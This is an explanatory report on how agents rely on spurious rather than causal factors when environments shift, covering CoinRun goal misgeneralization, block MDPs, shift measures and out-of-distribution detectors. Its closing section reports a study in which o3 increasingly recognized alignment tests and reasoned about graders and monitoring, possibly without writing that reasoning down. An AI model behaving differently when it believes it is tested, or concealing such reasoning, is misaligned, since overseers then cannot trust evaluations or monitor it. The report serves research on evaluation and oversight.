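# Spurious and causal factors in an agent's observations when the environment changes

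## Listing the factors behind an agent's observations

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly receives an observation (a camera image, a game screen, a written prompt) and picks an action until its task ends. Each observation depends on several underlying variables, called its factors. The factors of a game screen, for instance, include the positions of the player's figure and the enemies, and the background the artist chose. Researchers call a factor causal if it helps determine which actions succeed, and spurious if it is only correlated with success during training. An agent that has learned to rely on a spurious factor may fail, or may competently do the wrong thing, once that correlation ends.

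Training conditions rarely match the conditions of use exactly, so the problem arises in ordinary practice. Anyone who wants to know what a trained agent relies on first needs a list of candidate factors, because a test can only separate factors that someone has thought to distinguish.

### The coin game

Much of the cleanest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where the developer does not show the agent what to do but gives it a numerical reward that depends on its actions. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, to increase the total reward. The policy is usually a neural network. After training, the developer freezes the policy and tests it in situations that were not in its training. Deployment also puts the policy in new situations, but there its actions have real consequences.

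Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a platform game called CoinRun to measure how well agents handle new situations. The player's character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles lie between them, and touching one kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a seed number, so the supply of levels is practically endless. The agent observes a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on the character.

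Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the game into the example that most later discussion starts from. In their training levels the coin, worth 10 points, always lies at the right-hand end next to a wall. In their test levels it lies at a random spot that the figure can reach. During training, then, a policy of running to the wall and a policy of running to the coin earn exactly the same. (At test the agents mostly ran past the coin.)

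In this report, an environment is a setting with its own distribution of factors, and a level is one instance of an environment. The training levels, where the coin is at the end, make up one environment, and the test levels, where the coin can be anywhere, make up another. The change from one to the other is an environment shift.

### Causal and spurious factors

The observation *o* can be written as

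*o* = *g*(*c*, *s*, noise)

where *c* stands for the causal factors, *s* for the spurious ones, and noise for whatever else varies without any relation to reward. The function *g* is the process that turns factors into pixels: drawing code in a game, optics and a sensor in a robot. (Many papers use the letter *s* for the hidden state, which is roughly *c* here, and write the spurious part as η.)

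Changing a causal factor while holding all others fixed changes which actions earn reward. A spurious factor is correlated with reward in training, but changing it alone doesn't change which actions earn reward. For example, the coin's position is causal because moving the coin three tiles to the left means the figure must stop three tiles sooner, whereas changing the sky's color doesn't affect how to play well.

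A causal graph shows the same thing with arrows from each variable to whatever it directly affects. In the graph for one moment of the coin game, the coin's position, the wall's position and the noise each have an arrow to the observation. The arrow from the observation to the action is the policy. The action and the coin's position have arrows to the reward, but the wall's position does not. The level generator has arrows to both the coin's position and the wall's position. A single cause with two effects is called a fork, and this fork is the only reason the wall's position correlates with reward in training.

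We can tell a causal arrow from a mere association by intervening, which means setting one variable by hand. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) use the example of scurvy in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*. P(health | fruit) describes the sailors who happened to eat fruit, who may differ from the rest in other ways. P(health | do(fruit)) describes what happens when all sailors have to eat it. In the coin game, P(coin here | wall here) is 1 across the training levels, if "here" means the tile beside the wall. If we edit the level file to move the wall, the coin stays where it was, so P(coin here | do(wall here)) is almost zero.

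Applying the definition to a real game takes some care, and CoinRun has at least three traps.

- A wall that someone moves to a place between the figure and the coin blocks the way, and then it does change the right action. The end wall is spurious only over the range of positions in which it blocks nothing, so the list should state that range.
- Rewards come late. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, give the example of CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. Position and angle alone fix the reward at each moment, but predicting the total reward to come also requires the two velocities. Causes of causes count. In the coin game this makes the figure's speed a causal factor, since it decides where a jump will land.
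- The original CoinRun displayed that speed as two small squares painted into the upper left corner of the image. Speed is causal. The squares, strictly, are not: repaint them while the real speed stays the same and the correct jump is still the correct jump. An agent trained on that version could read its speed off the squares and would be lost without them. When Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, put CoinRun into Procgen, their collection of 16 such games, they left the squares out and noted that the game became significantly harder.

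A factor is spurious only relative to a task. Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that washes dishes in a kitchen. The positions of the dishes and the dirt on them matter, and the wallpaper does not. For a robot that strips the wallpaper, the reverse is true. The training reward does not always identify the intended task. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent usually went for the gem. That is an error if the developer wanted lines but not if the developer wanted yellow things, and the training levels are consistent with both. A person therefore has to state the intended task before anyone can mark the factors in a list as causal or spurious.

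### Environments that share a core and differ in looks

A standard way to formalize "the same game with a different appearance" builds on the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, and a rule giving the reward. The state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) introduced the block MDP under that name in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*. A block MDP has a small, finite number of hidden states, which follow one another as in an ordinary MDP. The agent receives only an observation that the hidden state emits, and there may be infinitely many possible observations. The defining assumption is that each observation can come from only one hidden state. The observations therefore fall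 into separate blocks, one per hidden state, and a perfect decoder from observation to hidden state must exist, although the agent does not start out with it. In a partially observable MDP, which is a looser model, one observation may fit several hidden states, so such a decoder may not exist. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a good decoder reduces a problem with *m* hidden states to an ordinary table with *m* rows, however many different observations there are.

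Zhang and colleagues extended this to a family of environments that share the same hidden states, actions, dynamics and reward. Each environment *e* has its own emission function *q*ₑ, which combines the hidden state with a spurious variable to produce an observation. In the basic version, the spurious variable is fresh random noise at each step. In a relaxed version, it depends on its own past values, and its dynamics may differ between environments as long as they don't affect the expected reward. A policy that depends only on the decoded hidden state would then work in every environment in the family, including those it never trained in.

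The coin game only partly fits the block MDP framework. Changing backgrounds fit it well, but one frame of the Procgen version does not show the figure's speed, and *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classes CoinRun as partially observable, so one image can belong to several hidden states. Moving the coin also changes the hidden state itself and how common each hidden state is, whereas the basic family of block MDPs lets only the appearance vary. Guarantees proved for block MDPs therefore apply to the coin problem more as intuition than as theorems.

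Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, work with a related model that comes closer to what goes wrong in games. Each level θ turns the underlying state *x* into an observation

*h*( *f*(*x*), *g*_θ(*x*) )

where *f* is the same in all levels and supplies the useful features (the figure, monsters, items), *g*_θ is new in each level and supplies backgrounds and textures, and *h* puts the two together. Observational overfitting means that the agent fits its behaviour to the *g*_θ of its training levels. What makes it tempting is that *g*_θ is also a function of the state. Within its own level the decoration can be perfectly informative.

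One practical example is the game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with 47 training levels and a reward for progress to the right. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the agent highlighted the on-screen timer, as well as clouds and textures, which slide backwards as the character runs forwards. An agent shown only the scoreboard still reached the full training target of 5,000 points, which is strong evidence that an agent can learn the training levels from the scoreboard alone. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation between runs of about 40. These gains are modest, so the timer was only part of the problem.

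A linear version of the model exposes the underlying ambiguity. Let the observation have two parts, *o*₁ = *Ax* and *o*₂ = *B*_θ*x*, where *A* never changes and each level draws its own *B*_θ, and where both matrices preserve all information about *x* (formally, *A*ᵀ*A* = *B*_θᵀ*B*_θ = *I*). Suppose the best action is *Px*. Now take the policy

action = α *PA*ᵀ*o*₁ + (1 − α) *PB*_θᵀ*o*₂.

In level θ this comes to α*Px* + (1 − α)*Px* = *Px*, the perfect action, for every value of α. Training on a single level therefore does not favor α = 1, which uses only the lasting features, over α = 0, which uses only the decoration. In a new level θ′ the last term becomes (1 − α)*PB*_θᵀ*B*_θ′*x*, and since *B*_θ and *B*_θ′ are unrelated, this part of the action is nearly meaningless. Song and colleagues prove that in a one-step case gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot remove the unwanted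 component. In their simulations the gap between training and test grew roughly with the square root of the number of decorative dimensions.

### Where spurious correlations come from

Sometimes a hidden common cause drives two factors. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Neither brightness nor traffic causes the other. The sun and people's daily routines determine both, and the car normally observes neither of these causes. A policy that has learned to expect light traffic in the dark can fail on the night of a big public event, when the road is dark and full. CoinRun also has a common cause of this kind. For each level, the original generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which then influences the number of sections, their length and height, and the frequency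 of obstacles. These features are therefore correlated across levels, although none of them causes another.

Other correlations come from the level designer's habits. Platform games traditionally run from left to right with the prize at the end, and so does CoinRun. The coin was already at the far right in the original 2018 game, which was built to measure generalization, so *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) is only partly right to describe the correlated features in Langosco's experiments as deliberately introduced. That description does fit some of the mazes. A less obvious case is Leaper, a Procgen game similar to *Frogger*, whose generator makes the number of road lanes and the number of water lanes rise and fall together. Some designers introduce a correlation on purpose so that they can test its effect. In one of Ding and colleagues' robot tasks, the red block is always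 on the right in training and then on the left in the test.

Selecting data can create a correlation that is absent from the environment and that the designer did not intend. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, points to image collections, where the main subject is usually in the middle of the frame. A learning algorithm trained on such images may learn to ignore the corners, and then fail when a badly mounted camera puts the subject there. Filtering can have the same effect less visibly. Suppose a developer keeps only the coin levels that a weak player manages to finish. Among those levels, longer ones will tend to have fewer saws, even if the generator chose length and number of saws independently.

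Finally, the agent's own behaviour can create the link. If an agent always takes the upper path after a green signal, it can later infer the signal from its location. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, and *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes it from correlations that the agent encounters but does not create.

Recording each factor's origin is useful because the origin determines which remedies are possible. A designer can quickly change a level generator. In the driving case, brightness depends on the sun, whose timing can't be changed, so the remedy is to collect data from unusual nights or use a policy that ignores brightness. Inspecting the level files will not reveal a correlation that comes from the agent's behaviour.

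### Why more images do not settle it

An algorithm cannot replace the list by extracting the factors from observations alone, however many it has. In machine learning, a representation that gives each underlying factor its own number is called disentangled. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that observations alone are not enough to find one. Any two or more independent factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways into new variables that each depend on every original factor, yet the new variables have exactly the same distribution as the originals.

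The simplest case takes two lines. Let *c* and *s* be independent, each following the standard bell curve, and define

*u* = (*c* + *s*)/√2 and *v* = (*c* − *s*)/√2.

Then *u* and *v* are also independent and follow the standard bell curve. For any process that draws images from *c* and *s*, there is another that draws them from *u* and *v* by first undoing the mixture and then drawing as before. Both processes produce the same images with the same frequencies. If an algorithm settles on *u* and *v*, no number of further images can show that it is wrong, even though changing the true factor *c* alone changes both *u* and *v*. The theorem extends this to other distributions, such as uniform ones.

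The coin game is a harder case than the theorem's setting because its factors don't vary independently. If the wall is always one tile to the right of the coin, then coin position, wall position minus one, and every weighted average of the two are equal in every training image. Any choice of weights therefore fits the training images equally well, as any α did in the linear example.

The result covers arbitrary data-generating processes, but real images have structure that a well-chosen method might exploit. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and the tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without access to the true factors. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised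 Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a model can count as disentangled by one score but not by another.

### What extra information helps

The most direct way to remove the ambiguity about a factor is to label each image with that factor's true value. This takes almost no work in a simulated game, because the program that draws the screen already has the coordinates of the coin and the wall. For photographs or text, people have to add the labels, and they can only label factors they have thought of.

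Zhang and colleagues treat each environment as an intervention on a single variable. The candidate causes are the variables whose relation to reward stays the same across all environments. One environment may not be enough to find the smallest causal set, but ten are no better than one if the coin is beside the wall in all of them.

Time order also helps, within limits. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) studies what an algorithm can learn from video without any record of the actions. If the irrelevant part of the image is independent noise in each frame, then learning to predict later frames, or to tell real pairs of frames from shuffled ones, provably recovers the hidden state, because encoding the noise helps with neither task. The guarantee fails if the irrelevant part is correlated over time, like geese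 walking about in the background, because a method can match up frames by following only the geese. Learning from video can then need exponentially more data than learning from recordings that include the actions.

Actions help separate the two kinds of factors, because pressing a button moves the figure but does not affect the geese. Du and colleagues build their decoder by training a model to predict the previous hidden state and action from the current observation. Background details do not help with that prediction, so the decoder drops them. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) describes a way to get a similar effect without action labels, using videos of two agents that behave differently. The factors the agents control unfold differently in the two sets of videos, while the other factors unfold the same way. In the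 simplest case, with two possible hidden states after one step, the best possible classifier for predicting which agent a frame came from is also the decoder. The proof requires that both agents ignore the background when they act and that the controllable part moves without randomness, and the method has so far been tested only on a toy problem.

None of this separates the coin from the wall. The screen is centred on the figure, so when the figure runs, the coin and the wall move across the image together, and both respond to the agent's actions in the same way. Being controllable and being causal are different properties. The agent's actions can rule out the geese, but to tell the coin from the wall, somebody has to edit a level so that the two are in different places.

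### A factor table for the coin game

The table below lists the factors of CoinRun as Langosco and colleagues used it, plus the painted squares of the 2018 version. The second column shows whether each factor meets the definition of a causal factor for the intended task of collecting the coin. The third column needs more than a yes or no, because a factor can vary widely in training but never independently of another factor. The end wall, for example, stands at a different distance in each level but always beside the coin. The answers also depend on the exact version of the game. For example, standard Procgen draws from a set of backgrounds, while *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a variant with a single background in training and unseen ones in the test.

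| Factor | Does it change the rewarded action? | Does it vary in training? | May it vary in deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the coin | Yes | Only with the length and layout of the level; always at the right-hand end | Yes, any place the figure can reach |
| Position of the end wall | No, as long as it does not block the way to the coin | Yes, but never apart from the coin | Yes, with or without a coin beside it |
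| Platforms, chasms and crates | Yes, they decide where to jump | Yes | Yes |
| Saws and enemies | Yes, contact is fatal | Yes | Yes |
| Speed of the figure | Yes, it decides where a jump lands | Yes | Yes |
| Painted speed squares (2018 version only) | No, if the real speed stays the same | Yes, but never apart from the real speed | Yes, the Procgen version has none |
| Difficulty setting (2018 generator) | No, it acts only through layout and obstacles | Yes, from 1 to 3 | Yes, a new generator may combine length and obstacles differently |
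| Background | No | Yes in standard Procgen, no in the single-background variant | Yes |
| Artwork of the figure, walls and objects | No, as long as their shapes and positions stay the same | Yes, within the game's stock of images | Yes |

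## Finding what separates training observations from test observations

A factor table records what a developer expects to change between training and deployment. The developer can check that expectation by pooling observations from the training and test environments and looking for differences that divide them into two groups. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the pooled observations vary most. Clustering groups similar observations without using labels that show which environment each came from. A classifier learns from those labels to predict which environment an observation belongs to.

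All three methods tend to find the factors whose distribution has changed. These factors may not matter for the task, and the agent may not use them.

### Why a changed factor dominates

Suppose an observation consists of two numbers, a causal factor *c* (say, a rescaled distance to the coin) and the brightness *b* of the screen. Within each environment, both have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The mean of *c* is 0 in both environments. The mean of *b* is 0 in training and 6 in the test.

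Now pool equal numbers of observations from each. The mean brightness of the pool is 3, and each environment's own mean lies 3 away from that. The variance of the pool is the variance within the environments plus the variance of their means:

Var(*b*) = 1 + (6/2)² = 1 + 36/4 = 10.

The variance of *c* is still 1, so the first principal component is the brightness axis, which accounts for 10/11 of the total variance, or 91%. K-means, a standard clustering method, splits the pool near *b* = 3 when set to find two clusters. About 0.13% of observations fall on the wrong side, because they are more than three standard deviations from their own environment's mean in the direction of the other's. The clusters therefore match the two environments almost exactly, and they contain almost no information about the coin.

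The effect can be larger in real images because a change in lighting affects every pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, brightening each of the 4,096 pixels of a CoinRun image by 0.1 moves the image by a squared distance of about 41 in each colour channel. Adding a coin that covers 16 pixels moves it by at most 16. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. The problem can persist inside a network too. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, includes among the causes of failure that style may dominate meaning in a detector's internal features.

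The dominance is not a law, though, and it's easy to break in the two-number example:

- PCA depends on the units. If we measure brightness in units ten times as large, its pooled variance drops from 10 to 0.1, and now *c* carries 91% of the total. Rescaling both factors to variance 1 leaves PCA with no preferred direction at all. (K-means would still cut along brightness, since that cut removes 90% of the variance of *b*, while cutting the bell curve of *c* in half removes only 64% of its variance.)
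- Small shifts barely register. With means 1 apart instead of 6, the pooled variance of brightness is 1.25, or 56% of the total. Two equal bell curves also merge into a single hump unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart, so there are no real clusters to find. The best classifier is right only 69% of the time.
- The mixture matters. If test observations make up 1% of the pool, the variance of brightness is 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 36, about 1.36.
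- Some other factor may vary more. Level layout differs a lot from level to level in both environments. If its variance were 25, it would take the first component while carrying no information about which environment an observation came from.

A classifier avoids the problems with units and layout because it is trained with the environment labels, but it helps little when the shift is small.

### The best linear separator

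A linear classifier gives each factor a weight, adds up the weighted factors and compares the sum with a threshold. Let δ be the difference between the two environments' means and Σ the covariance matrix within each environment, which we take to be the same in both. For a list of weights *w*, the gap between the environments is *w*ᵀδ and the variance within each is *w*ᵀΣ*w*. We want the gap to be large relative to the spread, so we maximize

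(*w*ᵀδ)² / (*w*ᵀΣ*w*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ*w* proportional to δ, and hence

*w* = Σ⁻¹δ.

If both environments are bell-shaped with the same Σ, no other rule, linear or not, separates them better.

In the example, δ = (0, 6), where the first entry is for the causal factor. When the two factors are uncorrelated, Σ is the identity matrix and *w* = (0, 6), so the causal factor gets no weight, as it should.

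Now let the factors have a correlation of 0.5 within each environment. Then Σ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, and its inverse has 4/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 off it. The weights become

*w* = (−2/3 × 6, 4/3 × 6) = (−4, 8).

The distribution of *c* is the same in both environments, but *c* gets half as much weight as brightness, with a negative sign, because it predicts some of the ordinary variation in brightness. Subtracting 0.5*c* from *b* reduces the variance from 1 to 0.75, so the gap of 6 is larger relative to the spread, and the error rate falls from 0.13% to about 0.03%. Someone who read the weights as a list of what had changed would wrongly include the coin. Where the factor values are available, it is safer to plot each factor's own distribution in the two environments side by side.

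### When no single factor changes

That check also fails if only the relationship between the factors changes. Suppose a causal factor *c* and a spurious factor *s* each follow the standard normal distribution in both environments, but their correlation ρ is 0.9 in training and −0.9 in the test. Plots of either factor alone look the same in both environments. The difference in means is zero, so the formula above returns zero for both weights. When the training and test observations are pooled, the two correlations cancel, and PCA finds no direction with more variance than the others.

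The information is all in the combination. Dividing one bell-curve density by the other and taking the logarithm leaves a single term:

log( *p*_train / *p*_test ) = 2ρ*cs* / (1 − ρ²).

The best classifier therefore uses only the product *cs*. If the product is positive, the observation probably came from training, and this rule is right about 86% of the time.

The coin game has the same structure but is less tidy. In a simplified version, the coin and the wall are each visible in half of all frames, both in training and in the test. In training they always appear together. In the test they appear independently, so a quarter of the frames show only the coin and another quarter show only the wall. The best classifier labels a frame as a test frame when exactly one of the two is visible, and it is right 75% of the time.

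In the real test levels, the coin's distribution also changes, because the coin can now appear near the start. The description of the shift also depends on which factors the developer lists. If the factors are coin position and wall position, the test levels combine mostly familiar values in a new way. If the list instead includes the distance between the coin and the wall, a factor that had one value throughout training now has many.

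### Measuring diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) named these two kinds of change in *OoD-Bench* and gave a measure for each. In a diversity shift, test observations contain factor values that were rare or absent in training. In a correlation shift, the values are familiar but are correlated differently than in training.

Let *p* and *q* be the probability densities in training and test, *z* the value of the non-causal features and *y* the correct label. *S* is the set of values *z* that occur in only one of the two environments, and *T* the set of values that occur in both. Then

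D_div = ½ ∫_S | *p*(*z*) − *q*(*z*) | d*z*

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √( *p*(*z*) *q*(*z*) ) Σ_y | *p*(*y*|*z*) − *q*(*y*|*z*) | d*z*.

D_cor and D_div both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are very rare in either environment. In the simplified coin frames, let *y* be whether the coin is visible and *z* whether the wall is. When the wall is visible, the coin is always visible in training but only half the time in the test, so D_cor = ½ and D_div = 0. For the CoinRun variant with one background in training and only unseen ones in the test, the background alone gives D_div = 1.

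For real images nobody has a list of *z* values, so Ye and colleagues find them by training a network to predict which environment an image came from, given the image and its label. To do this well, the network has to extract features whose relation to the label differs between the environments. They then estimate how densely each environment fills the space of those features, divide the space into *S* and *T*, and approximate the two integrals by random sampling. The network needs the label because in a colour-swapped data set the colours alone look much the same in both environments, and the swap can be detected only from colour and label together. A game agent has no labels, so the correct action would have to be used instead.

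| Data set | What differs between training and test | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons and sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Locations of wildlife cameras | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Which digits are red and which green | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA (modified) | How far hair colour goes with gender | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Nothing that people readily notice | 0.01 | 0.49 |

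The surprising result is in the last row, which covers a newer set of test photographs for the ImageNet collection. The images look like the originals, but networks do worse on them, and by this estimate most of the difference comes from correlations.

General-purpose distances between distributions are much worse at detecting this kind of shift. In one series of tests on Colored MNIST, the correlation between colour and digit class was 0.1 in training. Increasing the correlation in the test data from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the earth mover's distance, a common measure, only from 0.06 to 0.08, but raised the estimated correlation shift from 0.00 to 0.67.

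The estimates have weaknesses. For one set of hospital images, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07 ± 0.80, although the true value can't exceed 1. The strict definition counts only values that are absent from one environment. Two bell curves overlap everywhere, so the brightness example would have a diversity shift of zero, even with the means 6 apart. In practice the program treats any value with a density below 10⁻¹² as absent, so the result depends partly on that cut-off.

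*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses this distinction. It relates diversity shift to the older idea of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for each input does not. It treats correlation shift as a change in a hidden variable that affects both the label and some of the features.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose the test levels of the coin game have a moved coin and also a night sky that never appeared in training. The agent runs past the coin to the wall. We can ask three things about this, and each has a different answer:

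- What tells the environments apart? Mostly the sky, which fills much of the screen.
- What does the agent act on? The wall, if it would run there under any sky.
- What causes the failure? The coin is no longer beside the wall, and the agent follows the wall.

Comparing training and test observations shows only how the environments differ. To learn what the agent acts on, researchers have to change one factor and see whether the agent's actions change. To find the cause of the failure, they have to restore one factor in the failed levels and see whether the agent succeeds again.

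A classifier trained to distinguish failed runs from successful ones can miss the cause of failure. A robot experiment in *CUPID* (2025), a study of how to choose training data for robots, provides an example. A robot arm had to take a particular book from a shelf, pulling vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally otherwise. The training demonstrations contained both motions equally often, but horizontal pulls mostly came with a white background. All the tests used the white background, with small changes in the number and position of the other books.

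The robot succeeded in 44% of its 25 test runs. It often pulled horizontally even though a book lay on top, and that book fell. One of the methods compared trained classifiers to distinguish states in failed runs from states in successful runs. The classifiers appear to have detected the stacked book but not the white background.

The classifiers picked out the stacked book because it was present when the robot failed, whereas the background was white in every test run and so could not distinguish failures from successes. The book was a real condition of the failure, since the horizontal pull would have worked without it. But it is the wrong thing to correct for, because it is a causal factor that the robot ought to respond to. The robot chose the wrong motion because it relied on the background, which is spurious for the task. The method keeps the demonstrations that most resemble successful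 states, so it would tend to discard those with a stacked book, which are the ones that teach the vertical pull.

The study's own method starts from the training data. It estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the robot's actions in its trial runs, and combines these estimates with the outcomes of the runs. This pointed to the demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After the data was rebalanced, the success rate rose from 11 of 25 runs to 21 of 25 (84%), a large difference but from a small sample. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) gives the same figures and interpretation.

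A second experiment in the study shows a more basic limit of comparing starting images. The robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle by either sliding it or lifting it into place. For the test, the experimenters changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but was not visible to the camera. The robot had learned to slide the bin, and it failed every time. Comparing the starting images could not have identified the change, and there were no successful runs to compare the failures with.

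### How background sways out-of-distribution detectors

Many systems use an out-of-distribution detector to compare new inputs with the training data automatically. The detector scores each input by how unfamiliar it is, so that a person or a backup system can take over when the score is high. Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

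In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) gave the classic demonstration that background can mislead such scores. They trained a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is, on small pictures of clothing, and then showed it handwritten digits. The model rated the digits as more probable than the clothes, when it should have rated them as less probable. Using its ratings to detect the digits gave an AUROC of 0.091, far worse than guessing. The ratings correlated with the share of black background pixels (0.85), and digits have a lot of black around them.

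To fix this, they trained a second model on copies of the images with some pixels randomly altered, which destroys the shapes but keeps the overall statistics of the background. If background and object are independent, the log-probability of an image is the sum of a background term and an object term, so subtracting the second model's log-probability from the first's roughly cancels the background term. This raised the AUROC to 0.996. On bacterial DNA, where the confounding statistic was the share of the letters G and C, the gain was smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755. As *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out, someone has to discover the relevant background statistics and train a model of them, so the method still needs a list of factors.

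More recent detectors have related problems. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains networks to respond less strongly to background regions, because unfamiliar images usually share these regions with familiar ones. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on new inputs that keep the spurious factor but lack the object. One test used a classifier of urban and country cars and showed it street or country scenes without a car. The most common detector, which treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity, scored 0.385. A detector based on the distance to the nearest training examples scored 0.911, and the paper's own method scored 0.974. When the new inputs were portraits of bald men, shown to a classifier of hair colour, even the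 paper's own method scored only 0.616.

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that detectors can be worse at noticing an unfamiliar feature when it looks less like the object being classified. They trained networks to classify photographs of skin lesions, which are reddish, and tested whether detectors noticed ink marks on the skin. One widely used detector had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, although black looks less like anything in the training pictures. Most of the 40 methods they tested had a similar weakness. They also recoloured marks in the same images to rule out other differences between the photographs. They attribute the weakness to the inverse covariance matrix, the Σ⁻¹ in the separator, which several detectors use to measure distance. This matrix gives less weight to directions that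 vary a lot in training. Changes of colour lie largely along such directions, so a striking change of colour can add little to the measured distance.

Small or uniform changes are even harder. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested detectors that need no retraining or extra data. These performed close to chance on slight changes in the appearance of photographs, and most reached only about 0.74 to 0.76 on larger ones. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested whether detectors could separate known objects in an altered style from new objects. Existing methods scored between about 0.50 and 0.69, and the paper's new method scored about 0.80. According to *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), some detectors fall to about 0.5 when the same change in appearance, such as a change of weather, affects both known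 and unknown objects. The network's features still contain a direction that separates the two very well, but a detector calibrated only on the training data misses it.

### The encoder decides what can be separated

Most of these methods work on features, the numbers that an encoder network computes from the image. The encoder's training objective therefore affects which observations are close together.

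Suppose the encoder in the brightness example can keep only one number. If it is trained to reconstruct the observation with the smallest squared error, the best linear choice is the first principal component. Over the pooled data, keeping brightness loses 1 of the 11 units of variance and keeping *c* loses 10, so this encoder would group observations by environment. If the encoder is instead trained to maximize reward, and the right action depends only on *c*, then keeping *c* loses no reward and keeping brightness is useless, so it would group observations by the right action.

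But training on reward doesn't necessarily isolate the causal factors. In the coin game, an encoder that keeps only the wall's position loses no training reward. Its features would group together two test frames that have the wall in the same place but the coin in different places.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the corresponding argument for classifiers. A network can learn to distinguish cars from trucks without learning what sets a dog apart from both. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and a standard detector scored 0.537. In tests on larger networks, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, an advantage no real detector has, and it still couldn't separate them cleanly on the harder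 data sets. Choosing the most useful feature directions for a particular set of unfamiliar images raised scores by more than 10 percentage points on average, but in their example, the directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others.

Further training on the task can make detection worse. When Zohrabi and colleagues adapted a general-purpose encoder to a bird data set in which the background correlated with the species, detection generally declined.

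It makes sense to compare the training and test environments in two ways. Comparing raw images, or features from an encoder trained to reconstruct them, gives a broad list of what has changed. Comparing the agent's own features shows which of those changes reach the policy. If two observations produce identical features at the layer from which the policy computes its action, the action must be identical too. Different features can also lead to the same action, because a network can carry information that it never uses.

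### When the differing factor is the test itself

For a language model, two environments can differ in that one of them is a test. The scenarios that developers write to test a model may differ from ordinary requests in ways that a capable model can recognize. If the model's behaviour depends on those differences, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) tracked this through part of the training of o3, a reasoning model from 2025. During a stage meant only to improve the model's abilities, the share of alignment tests in which it wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability. More recent training runs also showed an increase in the broader category of reasoning about how someone might grade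 or monitor the answer. Such reasoning was rare in actual use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies, though the two figures come from different models.

A model may recognize a test without acting on that recognition. Earlier experiments found that recognizing tests did affect how often o3 misbehaved. But in one scenario, the model reasoned more and more about oversight as training went on, while its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it began.

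A model also doesn't write down everything it recognizes. In another scenario, the later stages of training cut written reasoning about graders and oversight from 54.9% of answers to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had started to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing such reasoning down.

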